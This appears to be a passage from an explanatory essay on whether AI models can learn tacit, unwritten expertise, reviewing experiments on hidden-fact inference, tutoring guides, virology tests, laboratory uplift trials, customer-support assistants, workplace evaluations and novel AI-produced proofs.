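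AI can also learn by practising. In the 2025 paper *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, the reinforcement learning pioneers David Silver and Richard Sutton argued that AI would come to learn mainly from its own interactions with the world rather than from human data. According to Hall in *Connecting Business Intelligence to Artificial Intelligence*, Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, expects language models to be replaced by "world models", which learn from visual information much as a young child does.

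If the machine also learns from its own observations, E, the limit becomes I(K;θ) ≤ I(K;T,E), which may be much higher. A robot that quenched 160 blades could find the right colour even if no smith had ever written about it. In his 2019 essay, Burja accepts that people can acquire tacit knowledge by working directly with the material, but says that true autodidacts are rare. This may matter less for a machine, which can make far more attempts than a person has time for.

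Those attempts have to be practical to repeat, and the learner has to be able to tell whether they succeeded. A smith can see that a blade has cracked, but a ministry may not find out for years whether a decision was good. Simulation makes attempts easier to repeat, but a learner can discover in a simulated forge only what follows from the physics its programmers included. If they left out the effect of phosphorus on steel, simulating more blades would not reveal it.

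### Collective knowledge

Collins expected machines to reproduce bodily skills but was more doubtful about collective knowledge. He counts riding a bicycle in traffic, unlike merely balancing on one, as collective knowledge because it depends on conventions that road users share and that differ from place to place. Burja's Waymo example is awkward for this view, because driverless taxis do drive in city traffic. Machines can evidently learn enough of at least one set of social conventions to do a job that depends on them.

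Traffic is an unusually favourable case, however, because it takes place in public, where a car's sensors can record it. Physicists decide whom to take seriously in private discussions. Georgescu and Narayanamurti suggest letting AI take part in all of a laboratory's life, including debating with colleagues at conferences, having coffee with them and supervising students, though they expect practical and ethical difficulties. One difficulty is that the machine's presence could change the conversation. Physicists who will tell a trusted colleague that a rival's paper is nonsense may be more careful in front of a system that records everything they say.

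## Experiments and workplace studies of models and unwritten expertise

Researchers have tested whether current models learn unwritten knowledge, which is a separate question from whether a machine could learn it in principle. The tests range from invented puzzles to studies of customer-support centres. Few involve knowledge that nobody could put into words, so what each result shows depends largely on which knowledge was unwritten in that test.

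### Inferring a fact that no document states

In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues replaced the names of five well-known cities with code names such as "City 50337". They then further trained GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, on about 25,000 statements, each giving a coded city's distance or direction from a named city at least 2,000 kilometres away. No statement identified a coded city, and the team added random errors to the distances so that the model could not simply match them to memorised figures. When asked which city a code name stood for, the model answered correctly 56% of the time on average, without writing out any reasoning. It essentially failed when the team instead put up to 200 of the statements in the question, which suggests that it had worked out the cities during training.

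In another task, which closely resembles the smith's blades, the team trained models on the results of individual coin tosses and asked how biased the coin was. It takes at least 122 tosses to tell a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time with 90% accuracy. The models' stated estimates were often poor, but for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models, the probabilities assigned to each answer still showed which coin the model had been trained on.

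The conditions favored the model, which received some 5,000 statements about each city, all on the same narrow subject, and could already locate Paris. It had to attach a new label to a familiar place, which is easier than forming an idea that appears in no text. On a harder task involving two unnamed arithmetic rules, it did better than chance but still poorly.

Newer models can do somewhat more. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), GPT-4o learned descriptions of invented chatbots and could then infer which had produced sample replies in its training data, while a smaller version of the model showed no sign of this ability. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) recounts a result closer to the case of the toy-horse carver. Betley and colleagues trained a model on examples of insecure code, and it could then state that its code was insecure.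 The model had put into words a habit it picked up from examples, which the carver failed to do.

However, this kind of inference is unreliable. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, argue that models draw true and false conclusions from new facts by the same mechanism, because the models associate concepts whether or not one causes the other. A model may therefore fill a gap in the record with something wrong.

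Reconstructing knowledge from traces in other writing is much less efficient than reading it directly. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical passages from a training corpus. For their largest models, the loss of medical ability was equivalent to cutting the computing power used in training by a factor of 7,000. The loss would have been far smaller if models could easily reconstruct medicine from the remaining text. But Rathi and Radford removed most of a field, and a model may more easily recover one missing detail when it has the rest of the subject to work from.

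### Turning experts' behaviour into instructions

Tacit knowledge is mostly know-how rather than facts like the hidden cities. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could extract know-how from a record of experts at work. They showed 320 excerpts from young pupils' online mathematics lessons to GPT-4o. Each ended with a pupil's mistake, a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert teacher would have given. The team asked the model to describe how the experts think, and it produced an eight-step guide.

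Other researchers had already turned interviews with four expert tutors into a three-step framework, which served as the experts' own account. Cho and colleagues then recruited people who had never tutored mathematics, gave them different guides, and had each reply to five new mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies out of 10 for usefulness and for caring. The following results for 456 participants are measured as the distance from an expert's reply to the same mistake.

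| Guidance the novices received | Average shortfall against experts, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o's guide, written without seeing any lessons | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's guide from the lessons, limited to three steps | 0.46 |
| Framework from interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's guide from the lessons, any number of steps | −0.09 |

Novices with the last guide did about as well as the experts and 0.52 points better than those with the interview framework. The lessons evidently mattered, since the guide that GPT-4o wrote without them had no such advantage. The format mattered too. When the team limited GPT-4o to three steps, the guide it wrote from the lessons did no better than the framework. The framework was also poorly suited to beginners, because it names about ten possible strategies, such as giving a hint or asking a question, without explaining when to use each. Experts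 might have closed much of the gap themselves if they had been free to write eight plain steps for novices.

Nearly all of the measurable advantage was in tone. The model's guide included advice to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, and about 60% of the replies from novices who used it opened with something like "Good try". The difference in usefulness was too small to distinguish from chance. Experts may well leave out encouragement when they explain their reasoning because it seems too obvious to mention. If so, it is a case of unwritten knowledge, though a shallow one. When GPT-4o itself wrote the replies, general advice on correcting students from university web pages worked about as well overall as the guide from the lessons, although the guide made the replies more useful.

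Eight experienced tutors mostly ranked a sample of replies as GPT-4o did, but agreed with it less about how useful the replies were than about how caring they were. Nobody measured whether a pupil learned anything, so the paper's title is too strong. The experiment does show that a capable model can find something in a record of experts' behaviour that their interviewers had not emphasised, and that beginners can use it.

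A model can also collect unwritten knowledge by asking for it. Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, built a program that questions a company's employees about the meaning of a table of data. It follows their suggestions about whom to ask next and criticises its own draft description. They tested it on employees simulated by language models, and it recovered all the information in 94.9% of 864 trials, sometimes without reaching the one specialist. But these simulated employees knew only facts they could state. Real employees may be too busy to answer, may prefer to keep what they know to themselves, or, like the carver, may not know that they know it.

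### Answering laboratory questions and doing laboratory work

Biologists have tested whether models know practical work and whether they can pass that knowledge on. The Virology Capabilities Test of 2025 consists of practical questions that virologists wrote about laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an evaluation group whose staff include a senior author of the later laboratory trial.

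The test is hard partly because of its format. The person or model has to pick out every correct statement from a list of four to ten. Random guessing would get a list of five exactly right about 3% of the time. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers only the questions that can be asked without images, and reports an expert score of 21.1% on them. It leaves out 172 of the 279 questions, including any that test what virologists recognize by sight.

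In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave the test to novices, who scored 27.7% with language models and 5.1% with only the internet. Experts without models scored 22.2%. There were only ten novices, with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, and they took turns working with and without the models. On most of the tests in the study, models alone scored higher than novices using them.

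These scores are good evidence that models know things about laboratory practice that are hard for a non-specialist to look up. They are weaker evidence about tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense, which can't be written down, because virologists wrote an answer to every question. The test can still include knowledge that nobody had written down before.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with minimal experience to do laboratory work with either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models of the time. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, unlimited attempts at five basic tasks and no teacher. Three of the tasks formed the main sequence, which 5.2% of the people with models completed, compared with 6.6% of those without.

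The trial had only four successes in one group and five in the other, so it could easily have missed a real benefit. It had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with models did better on four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further through each procedure. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The effect was probably positive, but much smaller than people had expected from the test scores. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the group with models would complete the sequence.

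A language model can answer test questions well without enabling a beginner to do the work, for several reasons. Whoever wrote the test question has already done much of the expert's work by noticing the problem, describing it in the right terms and listing the possible answers. A beginner at the bench has to notice that something looks wrong before asking about it, and may not recognise a bad answer. Errors also accumulate. If each of ten steps succeeds four times in five, the whole procedure works only about one time in nine. The beginner also has to carry out the advice by hand. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful source, ahead of any single language model, which fits Burja's view that video conveys skills that text does not.

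One result counts against the idea that tacit knowledge was the main barrier. Hong and colleagues expected growing cells to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet 55% of participants with only the internet succeeded, as did 69% of those with language models. The participants had no apprenticeship of the kind Burja describes, but they could watch demonstrations, try again and see whether the cells had survived.

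The models had the most trouble with a task that depended on choosing the right materials, where they often gave wrong answers. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, written for the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) analyzed the participants' conversations with the models. They also found that incorrect advice was frequent, and that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. Such errors concern knowledge that can be written down, so better models can correct them without learning anything unwritable.

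The trial may also have underestimated how much models could help people who knew how to use them. As METR points out, 40% of participants never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what was going wrong. Four new leading models came out during the trial, so its figures reflect the models of mid-2025 and are probably too low for those of late 2026.

### Learning from a company's best workers

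The best-known evidence from an ordinary workplace comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 support agents as their company gradually introduced an assistant based on a language model. During written conversations with customers, the assistant suggested replies that agents could use, edit or ignore. Agents with access resolved 15% more issues per hour on average.

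The gains went mainly to newer and less skilled agents, who became faster and better. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond suggest that the assistant had learned the habits of the best agents and was passing them on to the others. Their evidence is that the less skilled agents began to write more like the skilled ones.

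The developers had trained the assistant on the company's own recorded conversations and their outcomes. None of this data was public, so a chatbot trained only on the open web would have had little information about what calmed this company's customers or which questions quickly revealed faults in its software. The agents had never needed to explain these things, because they demonstrated them in writing all day. This counts against IDC's claim that tacit knowledge by definition never gets into a database, since in customer support a good part of it was already there, though nobody had extracted it.

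The study provides less evidence about work that leaves no such record. It also cannot fully separate the effect of good agents' habits from that of easier access to facts, since the assistant could point agents to the company's technical documents. The company introduced the tool in stages rather than assigning it at random, but comparing agents before and after they received it, and with agents still waiting for it, removes many of the obvious alternative explanations.

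### Falling short of an employer's standard

Models do less well when an employer judges the whole of a complex piece of work. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks drawn from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Human graders gave OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra an average of 65% against that standard, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher.

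The models' difficulty in picking out the key findings fits Burja's theory quite well. A research group has unwritten expectations about which findings deserve emphasis or when an argument is good enough to publish. New employees absorb these expectations from colleagues, but the models didn't have that opportunity.

A lack of unwritten knowledge explains the other weaknesses that Epoch found less well. The models tended to rely on their first attempt and to reuse existing ideas. Handbooks on research and writing advise people to revise, so a model that stops at a first draft is not missing unwritten knowledge. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. This could mean that they had not learned Epoch's standard, but it could equally be a bias towards their own style.

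The two leading models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, and neither had worked at Epoch, yet one came much closer to the standard. Something in how their developers trained them, rather than Epoch's unwritten customs alone, must account for that difference. Epoch could test how far its unwritten customs explain the models' shortfall by giving them its standard in as much detail as it can, along with examples of good and bad past work. If the scores rose sharply, the missing knowledge was unwritten but could be written down. If they hardly moved, either the models cannot apply the standard well or Epoch's staff cannot express part of it.

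### Results that no text contained

In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Because the construction was new, the model could not have copied it from text.

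The limit from information theory allows for such a proof, but the proof is strong evidence against the view that a model can only repackage what people have articulated. Mathematical arguments are unusually easy to check, however. OpenAI released a version of the proof for Lean, a program that verifies whether each step follows from the ones before. A model can use such a program to discard many bad arguments easily, and developers can use the same results to train the model through reinforcement learning.

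In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its general-purpose models could design new proteins intended to attach to particular targets, with some help from specialised biology models. About 11% of the designs attached to their targets, according to UA.News, which summarised a report in *Nature*. That is an impressive rate for work that usually needs specialised models, but only laboratory tests could show which designs worked. Binding is also one of the quicker properties to test, while establishing whether a protein makes a safe and effective medicine can take years.

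Scientific publications are a poor substitute for such tests because they show a tidied version of laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* therefore introduced 100 routine tasks that use raw experimental data. It argues that tests based on the images scientists select for their papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary results. Georgescu and Narayanamurti described much the same gap.

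More data may not be enough to correct weaknesses in judgment. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can design their own experiments in simulated copies of real laboratories, with most of the results taken from real data. The best model averaged less than 50 points out of 100. The most common experimental error by Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, was to accept an explanation without running a test that could distinguish it from the alternatives. Introductory science textbooks describe this mistake, but Polanyi would have said that students learn to avoid it only by practising, as medical students do at the bedside. A simulated laboratory at least gives a model an inexpensive place to practise.
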